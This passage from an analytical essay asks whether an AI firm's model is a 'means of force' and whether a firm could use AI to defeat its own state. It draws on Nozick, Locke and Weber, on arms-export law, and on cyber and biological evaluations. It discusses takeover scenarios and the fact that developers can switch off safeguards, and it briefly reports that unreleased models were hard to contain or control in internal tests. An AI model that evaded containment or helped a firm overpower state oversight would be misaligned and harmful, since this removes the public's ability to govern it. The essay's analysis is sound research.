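A few independents still enforce their own rights. The dominant agency may stop them from using unreliable procedures on its clients, because someone who punishes on poor evidence endangers people even when the person he punishes is guilty. Everyone has this right, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to exercise it against everyone else. Nozick calls the result a de facto monopoly because the agency claims no right that others lack.

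Nozick argues that the agency's clients must compensate any independent it disarms, because he can no longer threaten to punish them and is at their mercy. The cheapest way is usually to protect him against them, at a reduced price if he cannot afford the full one. They owe him only his net loss. Similarly, Nozick says, those who forbid an epileptic to drive must pay him enough that, together with what he saves by not running a car, he can take taxis. Once the agency protects everyone it has disarmed, Nozick counts it as a state, although it falls slightly short of Weber's definition because it does not claim to be the only source of the right to use force.

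Mack recounts that Nozick was partly answering the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard, who had argued to him in the late 1960s that even a minimal state depends on violating the rights it is supposed to protect. Nozick's reply succeeds only if compensation can make up for a prohibition that the independents never accepted.

### Whether Firm C would be a wrongdoer or a new state

Firm C is not a state by Nozick's criteria, because it settles no disputes and protects nobody. Nozick thinks a dominant agency has a greater entitlement to punish than its rivals because so many people have authorised it to act for them. In his example, diners who choose a restaurant authorise it to serve and bill them. Firm C has no clients who give it an entitlement to punish, because subscribers to an AI system authorise nothing that involves force.

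Firm C is not yet a wrongdoer either. Nozick calls an agency that attacks people an "outlaw", and Firm C would become one if it used its model to extort money or obedience. He expects an open aggressor to have a harder time than a state, since its victims feel no duty to cooperate. But a firm whose models could do most of the work would need less cooperation. If Firm C instead began to protect everyone in the territory and judge their disputes fairly, it would be on its way to becoming a state. Nozick allows newcomers to compete with the dominant agency and even replace it.

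The harder question is whether the existing state may stop Firm C from becoming so strong. Nozick approaches it through a two-person game. Each person can either join a protective agency and try to keep the other from joining one, or stay out. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the person who chooses the row.

| | The other joins and forbids | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Joins and forbids** | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
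| **Stays out** | 0, 10 | *x*, *x* |

As long as *x* is below 10, joining and forbidding leaves each person better off whatever the other does. They get 5 instead of 0 if the other person also joins and forbids, and 10 instead of *x* if the other doesn't. If *x* is 7, both end up with 5 when they could have had 7. As in Hobbes, each has a self-interested reason to disarm the other, but Nozick denies that they have a right to.

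Nozick argues from the ethics of war. A country may strike an enemy that is about to attack, but not a neighbour that is merely growing stronger and might attack one day. Nozick shows that probability does not explain the difference. If a country starts the countdown on a new device that might conquer its neighbour, the neighbour may defend itself, even if the device is no more likely to succeed than a growing power is to attack within ten years. The device can do its harm without anyone making another decision, whereas a growing power would still have to decide to attack. Nozick concludes that nobody may prohibit an act that is harmless unless the agent later decides to do wrong, except when the act is a planned step towards that wrong. He accepts that people who follow this rule may later be too weak to defend themselves.

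This directly contradicts the superiority version. If Firm C built its model for respectable reasons and has no plan to attack, the state may not forbid the model just because it is powerful. Many readers will find this hard to accept, because in Firm C's case the state would have to wait until it could no longer act.

The device example does, however, give the state another reason to prohibit running the model. If the model might cause a disaster without any further decision by the firm, because the firm cannot fully control it, then running it resembles starting the countdown, and Nozick's own principle allows others to prohibit that. The same reason would apply equally to a model in a government laboratory.

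Nozick extends the same reasoning to preventive restraint, his term for any restriction, including gun control, that aims to lower the risk that someone will violate others' rights. He sees little room for legitimate restraint of this kind and insists that the public compensate the people it restrains. He suggests that compensating someone detained only because he is dangerous would require housing him in something like a guarded resort hotel. A state that disarmed Firm C on this basis would have to compensate it for the disadvantage, but the amount need not equal the model's market value.

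### Fabre's defence of private soldiers

Governments already use private contractors in war, although philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable. *The wrong of mercenarism* (Cordelli 2023) reports that in 2020 there were almost twice as many private contractors as American soldiers in Afghanistan. Fabre argues that such arrangements are morally acceptable under strict conditions. On this view, it matters whether the war is just and how the soldier fights, but whether a state or a company employs the soldier makes no difference in itself.

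Fabre first argues that recruits to the army and to a private military company both agree to kill for pay, so it is hard to allow one and forbid the other. She finds this insufficient because both parties to a contract must be entitled to make it, and a state, unlike a recruit, has no interest in earning a living. Her second argument is that a state needs the means to defend its own people, and sometimes other people, against unjust attack. If it may buy guns and pay a regular army for that purpose, it may also pay private soldiers. The war must have a just cause and do less harm than good, and the soldiers must use only necessary and proportionate force and spare non-combatants. Fabre says that current practice does not meet these conditions. She also applies them to regular armies, so their soldiers may not kill in an unjust war either.

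Dorfman and Harel could reply that even a just killing is not the public's act when a mercenary does it. Fabre's comparison with guns doesn't fully rebut this, because the soldier who fires a purchased gun is still a public servant. But Firm B is much closer to the gun maker than to the mercenary. It sells a tool, and public servants decide how to use it, so Fabre, Dorfman and Harel could all accept the sale.

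Fabre also gives Firm B a reason to be careful about what it sells. She argues that people who supply an unjust war can share responsibility for it, and mentions the leading industrialists from Flick, Krupp and IG Farben who stood trial in 1947 and 1948 for complicity in Nazi Germany's war crimes. She finds it plausible that an army has to go to war when its civilian leaders order it to, whereas a private company has no duty to accept the contract. A supplier that can share responsibility for a war must have some freedom to stay out of it. This reasoning supports declining a contract more clearly than accepting one and then limiting how the army may fight.

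Fabre's argument does not support Firm C. She discusses only private forces that states hire for use abroad, so a government still decides whether to fight. Her argument is consistent with the permission version.

### When the government acts unlawfully

The moral arguments for the monopoly require a state that is legitimate, whereas Weber required only that people believe it is. For Locke, people give up their private right to punish in return for a government that protects their lives, liberty and property. They hand over this power on trust, so rulers who set out to destroy what they were supposed to protect put themselves at war with the people, who no longer owe them obedience and may resist. On this view, a state can claim the monopoly only as long as it remains legitimate.

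Hobbes thought that a right of this kind would bring back the war that government was supposed to end, because everyone would judge for himself when to use it. Locke answered that people put up with a great deal, and that only a long series of abuses moves enough of them to rebel. His answer assumes that a rebellion needs many people, since a few hotheads cannot overturn a government without wide support. It fails for Firm C, whose directors could act on a minor or imagined grievance without persuading anybody. Locke also says that the people judge whether their rulers have broken the trust placed in them, and that power then returns to society, but he gives no private body a right to take it.

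Most unlawful government falls short of tyranny. Suppose an elected government that otherwise obeys the law orders Firm B to help with surveillance that the constitution forbids. The state keeps its monopoly on force in general, but it cannot use that monopoly to justify this order. Locke holds that an official who exceeds his legal power stops being a magistrate in that matter. The Kantian argument reaches the same conclusion, because an official acting outside his mandate is imposing a private will. Even Kant, who rejected any right to rebel, held that the duty to obey does not extend to anything that conflicts with inner morality. So Firm B may refuse to take part.

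The firm's lawyers may be wrong about the law, though, and Locke rules out force wherever the injured party can still appeal to a court. Refusing to supply a service is not force, so the firm can refuse openly and let a judge decide. If it loses, its own reading of the constitution does not entitle it to ignore the ruling.

On Locke's account, a government that cancels elections, defies the courts and turns the army on its citizens has no claim to the monopoly. Giving it decisive AI would also create the kind of domination that Pettit condemns. Firm A could rightly refuse to hand over its model. Firm C could even help defend people against attack, with the same right as any other defender and under the same limits on force. Victory would not entitle it to govern them, and it would have to give up its power over them as soon as they could choose a government.

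## Whether a general-purpose AI model counts as a means of force

The arguments for the state's monopoly are about force. They apply to a developer only if its model is a means of force, something that lets its holder coerce or destroy. A tank clearly is one. It is harder to classify a model that can write a wedding speech in the morning and look for weaknesses in a power company's network in the afternoon. Lawyers who write rules about weapons have dealt with similar cases for decades, and their rules draw on four different tests:

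- Design: what did its makers build it to do?
- Use: what do the people who have it do with it?
- Effects: how much harm could it cause?
- Further work: how much more would someone have to do before it caused that harm?

### Design: "specially designed" in US arms export law

American companies need a licence from the State Department to export anything on the US Munitions List. Some entries name an article outright, while others cover only parts, software or equipment that is "specially designed". Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, software meets that definition if development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the military performance in the entry, or if it is for use in or with a defence article. A list of exclusions then removes much of this. It exempts ordinary screws and wire, even in a fighter jet, and software that its makers developed as a general-purpose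 product, with no particular kind of equipment in mind. The exporter has to prove that the software was developed this way, using documents from the time. The buyer's intended use is not, by itself, a factor.

The exclusion for general-purpose software would cover almost any frontier model. But a developer's intentions do not limit what its model can do. Firm C might have complete and honest records showing that it only ever wanted to sell an office assistant. Even so, training a model to write good software also makes it better at finding mistakes in other people's software, which is much of what an attacker needs.

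### Use: Article 36 of Additional Protocol I

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol doesn't define these terms. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads them broadly in its 2006 guide to such reviews, and advises states to consider how their forces expect to use an item as well as how it works. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but its defence department reviews new weapons under its own policy.

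An army that buys an AI assistant to draft press releases has bought office software. If its staff start using the same model to rank targets, they have changed how the army fights, and there is a good argument that the army should carry out a review.

A recent American rule on chips also depends partly on use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

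The use test alone applies too late for some versions of the state monopoly principle. Someone who keeps a nuclear bomb in his cellar could destroy a city, even if he has not used the bomb. Article 36 also binds only states, so a private firm that acquired a weapon would have no duty under it to review the weapon.

### Effects: the Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual* is a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. They wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and its second edition appeared in 2017. It is not a treaty, but government lawyers often consult it. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as a use of force.

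The experts also listed factors that states are likely to weigh, including the severity of the harm, how quickly and directly it follows, and the operation's military character. An operation that kills people or destroys equipment is a use of force, but propaganda that aims only to weaken confidence in a government is not. The experts could not agree whether crashing a major stock exchange would be an armed attack, the graver category that permits a state to defend itself by force.

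The *Manual* classifies operations rather than objects, so the question for a model is whether its holder could use it to carry out an operation that would qualify. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. That judgment is also relevant to suppliers, because the court found that arming and training rebels amounted to a threat or use of force, but that merely giving them money did not. The *Manual* extends the finding on arming and training to a state that gives an armed group malware and teaches it how to use it against another state.

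Defining a means of force by its effects alone would include too much. The owner of a chemical plant could poison a town, and the operator of a dam could flood a valley. Both need strict safety rules, but few people would say they threaten the state's monopoly on force.

### Further work: encryption software

Until 1996 the US Munitions List covered most encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can decode them. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department to rule on Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers. The department let him export the book but treated a disk with code from it as a munition, partly because a user could easily turn the files into a working program. A reader of the book would have had to type the code in first.

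That was too little work to support a lasting distinction. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and produced a working version without anyone exporting the software. By then President Clinton had moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more permissive list, and in 2000 the government stopped requiring individual licences for most of it. Online shops and banks needed encryption, and foreign companies were already selling it. Military cipher equipment stayed on the Munitions List.

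Encryption was on a munitions list for years although it cannot injure anyone. The government was concerned that it stopped intelligence agencies from reading messages. So whether something is on such a list does not prove whether it is a means of force.

Some American courts held during these disputes that source code was a form of speech. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether the same is true of model weights. AI developers also face the problem that defeated the encryption rules. They lose control of their weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

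### The American control on model weights

The United States briefly had an export classification for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created it for advanced "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and the bureau would presume against granting one, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). Published weights were exempt, as were unpublished models less powerful than the best published ones, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained.

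This control depended on the size of the training run, regardless of what the developer intended. Size was a rough substitute for effects, since a bigger run usually produces a more capable model. The exemption for published weights followed the same reasoning as the encryption reforms, because a licence cannot stop foreigners from getting what they can already download.

The bureau never enforced the control. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not apply the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department should have submitted this decision to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect. On 19 November 2026 the bureau formally rescinded the rule, which removed the classification for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim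 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argued earlier in 2026 that the administration was increasingly treating AI like a weapon. That description reasonably fits the June export order against two Anthropic models, but the order relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses, not on a listing of the models.

American export law has also traditionally distinguished between receiving software and using it remotely. For years the bureau held that no export took place when foreigners used software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley Rein describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the distinction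 to hosted models, whose users never see the weights. The government could reply that a rival laboratory can train its own model on enough of a hosted model's answers, a process called distillation. The essay argues that this is probably not enough, because people can also reverse-engineer a finished program, with difficulty, but the regulations do not treat giving one to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

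### The same model in four forms

Suppose a developer trains one model that exists in four forms. The raw weights are files on the developer's servers. The public assistant runs on the same weights, but with refusals and filters. The network agent has tools for scanning and breaking into computers, and can work alone for hours. The targeting component receives data from an army's sensors and suggests targets to officers. The table shows whether each form counts as a means of force under each test.

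| Form | Design | Use | Effects | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | No | Not until someone adopts them for fighting | None while the files sit idle; possibly severe once someone runs them | Yes, if the holder has the computers and the harm needs only software |
| Public assistant with safeguards | No | No for ordinary customers; arguably yes if officers plan attacks with it | Usually no | Usually no, because users must first get past the safeguards |
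| Agent able to attack networks | Only if its makers built it for attack | Yes for an attacker; no for a company testing its own defences | Yes if it can destroy equipment or endanger lives; no if it only steals data | Yes |
| Component of a targeting system | Yes for the adapted parts; probably no for the underlying model | Yes | Yes, together with the weapons it directs | Yes inside the system; no without the sensors and weapons |

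The tests agree most about the targeting component. Even there, American arms export law might treat the software connecting the model to the weapons as specially designed, but the model itself as a general-purpose product. A supplier could then truthfully call the model ordinary software while an army was using it as part of a weapon.

The tests differ most on the raw weights. Under the design or use test, the weights are an ordinary business asset, because nobody designed them for war or is using them that way. But someone who has them and enough computers might be able to attack a network within days, so under the further-work test they may be closer to a weapon in storage.

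For the network agent, the design test can give odd results. The Commerce Department's controls on hacking tools cover software specially designed or modified to create, direct or deliver "intrusion software". The controls might not cover a general coding agent that turned out to be excellent at breaking into networks, even though they would cover a much weaker tool built for that purpose.

The state monopoly principle, when applied to a developer, concerns the developer's own power, which people often misjudge by looking at its public assistant. Safeguards make it harder for customers to cause harm, but the developer has the weights and can run the model without the filters. Evidence that customers cannot misuse the assistant is therefore weak evidence about what the developer could do with the model.

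Which test to use should depend on the version of the principle. The permission version is about who uses force, so use and effects are the relevant tests. The superiority and custody versions are about what a holder could do, so effects and further work matter most. Design is still useful as evidence of intentions, because a company that secretly built an attack tool would be harder to trust than one that discovered an unwanted ability in an ordinary product.

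### The case that AI is too general

Horowitz and Kahn, who deny that AI is a weapon, are among the writers who compare it to electricity. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe develop this comparison furthest in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that research on military innovation has focused on narrow inventions, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and neglected general-purpose technologies. Using electricity as their main case, they find that such technologies affect armies broadly and after a delay, with much of the effect coming through civilian industry. They also find that armies backed by a strong industrial base gain the most.

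This supports the claim that AI is not one weapon, but not the further claim that AI has little military importance, since Ding and Dafoe expect it to transform armed forces profoundly. A government that accepted their account would care a great deal about its AI industry, but it might focus on education and investment instead of taking custody of particular models.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish what a model can do in principle from its holder's power to change the world. That power depends on applications, organisations and adoption, which is slow. They also argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password, and the request may not show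 which. They therefore put more trust in defences applied later, such as email filters. If they are right, whether a model is a means of force depends largely on its circumstances.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their essay cannot settle whether a model is a means of force. They later qualified the "normal" label. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster progress, they agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI far more general and autonomous than 2025 systems, would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future.

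The comparison with electricity often also includes a forecast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone a military technology that prevails over all others. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how powerful AI will be. A technology could be very general and still give one holder an overwhelming advantage.

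In Noahpinion, Smith compares AI agents to cars. A driver can kill many people by steering into a crowd, but the public may still buy cars because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. He argues that restricting AI agents would likewise forgo large gains in productivity. But he suspects the real reason agents are unregulated is that nobody has yet used them as weapons, and he points out that the world did not realise how destructive airliners could be until September 2001.

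His example shows that the ability to kill is not a sufficient reason to ban a product. Such a product can still be a weapon, as a car is when someone drives it into a crowd. Cars are also registered and their drivers need licences, so treating AI like a car would still allow rules. However, owning a car does not enable anyone to defeat an army. The comparison is a good defence of Firm A's right to sell an assistant, but it gives Firm C little support.

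### Why generality is not enough

Dangerous pathogens also have peaceful uses. Laboratories keep anthrax bacteria to study the disease and develop vaccines, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows this. The convention forbids biological agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether holding an agent is legal depends mainly on its purpose.

American law also controls possession. Under the federal select agent rules, a laboratory that holds certain pathogens must register with the government, and staff with access to them must pass a security check. The rules exclude some weakened strains, which would need much more work to become dangerous. They also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, although the material itself is not a virus. A laboratory must register even if it uses the pathogens for peaceful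 purposes.

Raw weights resemble that genetic material in some ways. They do nothing in storage, they are easy to copy, and a trained person with the right equipment may be able to turn them into something dangerous. But restrictions on anthrax inconvenience a few laboratories, while restrictions on capable models could affect most of the economy. This wider impact is a reason to make AI rules narrower and less burdensome, but it doesn't change how dangerous the weights are.

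The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates the "conversion time" from nuclear material to bomb components at about seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel. Anyone making a similar estimate for an AI model would have to specify the harm and what equipment the holder already had.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject the comparison between AI and electricity because it understates the danger to national security. They instead compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can be useful but can also cause mass destruction. They also argue that superintelligence would be more than a new weapon, because it would speed up all military innovation. A model that could design drones, plan supply routes and write malware might well matter more in a war than any single weapon.

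Still, something can be militarily important without being a means of force. The armies of 1914 depended on railways more than on any one type of gun, and governments made sure they controlled the railways in wartime. But running a railway did not give a company the means to bombard a city. A model that only helps other people build and move weapons is like a railway in this respect. The state may need reliable access to it, and may have reason to regulate it, even if the firm has no force of its own.

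The comparison with electricity weakens as models do more of the work themselves. An engineer who wanted to use electricity as a weapon had to design a device. A capable agent can do some of the design, write the software and carry out the attack, which can leave less work for the attacker even though nobody built the model as a weapon. Smith draws a related distinction between a chatbot that explains how to do harm and an agent that can do it.

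How much work remains depends on the kind of attack. An attack on a computer network may need only software and a connection. A biological attack needs materials and laboratory work, even if an agent can order some of it from a commercial laboratory, as Smith imagines. An invasion needs vehicles, ammunition and factories. Smith quotes a reader who noticed that the hobby of flying model aircraft had led to drones that destroy oil refineries, but those drones still needed explosives. The same AI model could therefore be a means of force in sabotaging a power grid but only a planning aid in a land war.

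### Whether force has to be physical

Many of the harms people fear from AI involve no explosives. Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Defense Department official, argues in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025) that soldiers no longer hold a near-monopoly on the tools of mass coercion. She thinks new technology has made it harder to say what counts as "war" or even "force".

Some of the examples are cyberattacks. The Stuxnet virus physically damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, led to petrol shortages across the eastern United States as worried drivers filled their tanks. Another example is Elon Musk's refusal in September 2022 to provide Starlink satellite internet in Crimea, which meant Ukrainian forces could not rely on it for a planned attack. She also describes how the Department of Government Efficiency,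 a small team under Musk, took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems in early 2025. Within weeks it had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or cancelled billions of dollars in spending, "all without a shot fired".

Brooks shows convincingly that someone can coerce large numbers of people without an army, but this does not make all coercion force. Stuxnet broke machines, Musk withheld a service, and the efficiency team relied on access and authority that the President had given it. Calling all three "force" would hide the differences that matter for deciding who did wrong and what the remedy should be.

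Weber limited the state's monopoly to physical force, though he recognized that people can also coerce others without violence. *Economy and Society* (1922) distinguishes the state from the church, which uses "psychic coercion" by granting or denying religious benefits. It also discusses the power that comes from a dominant market position, such as a large bank's ability to dictate terms to borrowers. A developer that threatens to cut off a customer uses power much like the bank's.

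His phrase "physical force" can still stretch to cover some cyberattacks. Violence is important enough for the state to monopolise mainly because it injures people and destroys things, and it makes little difference whether the attacker uses a hammer or a computer. On this reading, Stuxnet was physical force. An attack that killed patients by switching off a hospital's equipment would also count, as would a credible threat of one. Stealing documents and spreading lies would not, although both may be serious crimes. The pipeline attack is a borderline case, because the company itself stopped the flow of fuel after criminals had infected its computers. The stock exchange case that divided the Tallinn experts is another.

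The definition of a means of force should not cover refusals of service. If withholding something important were force, a dockers' strike or a bank's refusal to lend would need the state's authorisation, and the state's monopoly on force would include refusing service. The word "coerce" in the definition must therefore mean coercion by physical harm or the threat of it. People who worry about Musk's power over Starlink have better arguments than calling it force. Pettit's account of domination applies to unchecked power of any kind, and an army's dependence on one supplier is a problem for civilian control whether or not anybody used force.

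### What this means for the three firms

As long as Firm A's safeguards work, it does not give its customers a means of force, but it may still hold one itself. If its model could carry out destructive network attacks with little further work, the weights would be a means of force, even though the firm has no military customers and no wish to hurt anyone. A firm whose model lacked that ability would not hold a means of force, however valuable the model was.

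When Firm B's model drafts reports for the military, it is office software. In a targeting system, the model becomes part of a means of force, but the military holds the weapons and decides when to fire them. Firm B can withdraw the model, which may seriously harm the military but is not an act of force. Like Firm A, Firm B could hold a means of force in its own right if its model could carry out destructive attacks on networks.

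Whether Firm C has a means of force now depends on how its model would defeat the state. If the model could disable the army's communications and the electricity supply from computers the firm already controls, the firm has one. If the firm would first have to build factories and a fleet of drones, the model is closer to plans for an army, and the state would have time to notice the construction and stop it.

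## Whether a firm's AI could defeat or disable a state

The superiority version of the state monopoly principle concerns a private body that could defeat or disable the state. People who apply it to AI developers often cite evidence of lesser capabilities. A developer whose model can sabotage a network may pose no threat to the government, just as a gun shop poses none despite holding many weapons.

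### Three claims about decisive AI

When people call AI decisive, they may mean any of these:

1. AI helps a military that uses it.
2. AI could let one state beat another.
3. AI could let a firm beat its own state.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI helps armies. The officers who told Amodei that losing Claude would set them back by months were describing that kind of help. His remark about nuclear weapons and North Korea concerned one state gaining power relative to another. Applying the superiority version to a firm requires showing that the firm could defeat its own state.

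The first two claims don't show this, because an army combines a model with things that a firm lacks, such as soldiers. Suppose a model makes every soldier three times as effective. A state with 100,000 soldiers then fights as though it had 300,000, and may beat a neighbour with an army of the same size. A firm with no soldiers gains no military strength this way. AI would have to replace an army before a firm could beat its state. For example, the firm's model might win through computer networks alone, or run factories that make armed drones.

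The firm's task is easier than an invading army's in one respect, because the firm doesn't have to occupy or govern anything. If it resists state compulsion, it wins as long as its computers stay on and nobody can arrest its staff or punish the refusal.

"Disable" also needs a threshold. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti broke into the networks of Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies. Tax and customs systems stayed down for weeks, and the president declared a national emergency. The government refused to pay the ransom and kept governing. If that counts as disabling a state, criminals did so before today's AI existed. On a stricter standard, a firm disables a state only if the state can no longer enforce its decisions against the firm and cannot recover before the firm has secured its position.

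### What the British cyber test found

The best recent evidence is about computer networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before their release. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models fared on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. The models had to break in without human help. In earlier tests AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but this time it left none. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

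| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test's limits. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies for customers, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do. But this is the right condition for judging a developer, because a developer can switch off its own safeguards.

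Other limits of the test matter more. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started in roughly the position of an intruder who had a foothold but no login credentials. The network had automated controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond, so the test does not show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do lasting damage on a live network. The simulated network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but less to search.

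AISI nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and the pace of improvement supports that. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI network, which did have a planted route. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute took five months to build Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did.

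Tests on real software and hardware give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A state's best-protected systems are presumably closer to that category than to the others.

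Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. These attackers mostly used open models or resold access, so their attacks are weak evidence of what a frontier developer could do with its best model.

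### From one network to a whole state

A government depends on thousands of networks. If entering each one cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, entering 10,000 would cost about $1.7 million, which any frontier developer could afford.

The difficulty comes after the first break-ins, when officials notice, disconnect machines and warn each other. Armies can fall back on radio and couriers, and some of their systems are not connected to the internet. Entering a network also does not in itself destroy anything, and stealing documents is not an act of force. To disable a large state this way, a firm would have to do serious damage in many places at nearly the same time, then prevent repairs for long enough to matter. No published test comes close to measuring whether a firm's AI could do this.

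Defenders can use AI too, although perhaps less freely. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that automated defences would struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If he is right, a firm attacking the state would have an advantage even if both had the same model. The state might still recover from the attack, and in the meantime it could send the police to the firm's datacentre.

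### Weaknesses in encryption

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that a software update or an order came from the stated sender. Someone who could secretly break widely used cryptographic systems could read other people's messages or impersonate them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered that some cryptographic methods on which internet security relies are weaker than experts had thought. The flaws are mathematical and were there from the start, so no software update introduced them. They don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies said that they had promptly told the US government and that the public faced no immediate threat.

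Outsiders cannot check how serious the problem is, because the companies named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods. Official statements also differed in tone. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). On the same day the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

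The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

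This is the closest public example of private firms holding the kind of knowledge that states normally guard. For some time, perhaps only days, employees of two companies knew of weaknesses that their government may not have known about. If they had kept the weaknesses secret and exploited them, they might have had an intelligence advantage over officials who relied on the affected systems.

But reading a state's messages would not be enough to defeat it. British codebreakers read much of Germany's military traffic in the Second World War, and the Allied armies still had to fight their way to Berlin. The advantage would also shrink as organisations moved to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027. Both companies found weaknesses separately, so the episode isn't evidence that either is far ahead of the other.

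### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

That result is reassuring about untrained people using the models of that time. It is weaker evidence about models eighteen months newer, and a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower biological and chemical risk threshold, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would detect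 a sudden jump in capability in advance.

Safeguards on published models may not last either. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models worked, but that someone might be able to undo it by training the model further.

Most of this evidence concerns customers and strangers, whereas a developer could hire experienced virologists and give them a model without filters. Yet a pathogen would be a poor weapon against a firm's own state, because it would not stop police from entering the firm's offices and would infect the firm's own staff and customers. It could serve as a threat, like the single bomb in Smith's example, and a government that believed the threat might hesitate to enforce an order. That would be a case of a firm resisting its own state, but it would require directors willing to risk mass death, including their own.

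### How a short lead could become a large one

All these tests cover models that outsiders could examine or that their developers chose to discuss. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The joint statement on cryptography confirms that unreleased models have produced important findings. Public results are therefore a lower bound on what the leading firms' models can do.

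How far a leader could pull away depends on the pace of research. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues as follows:

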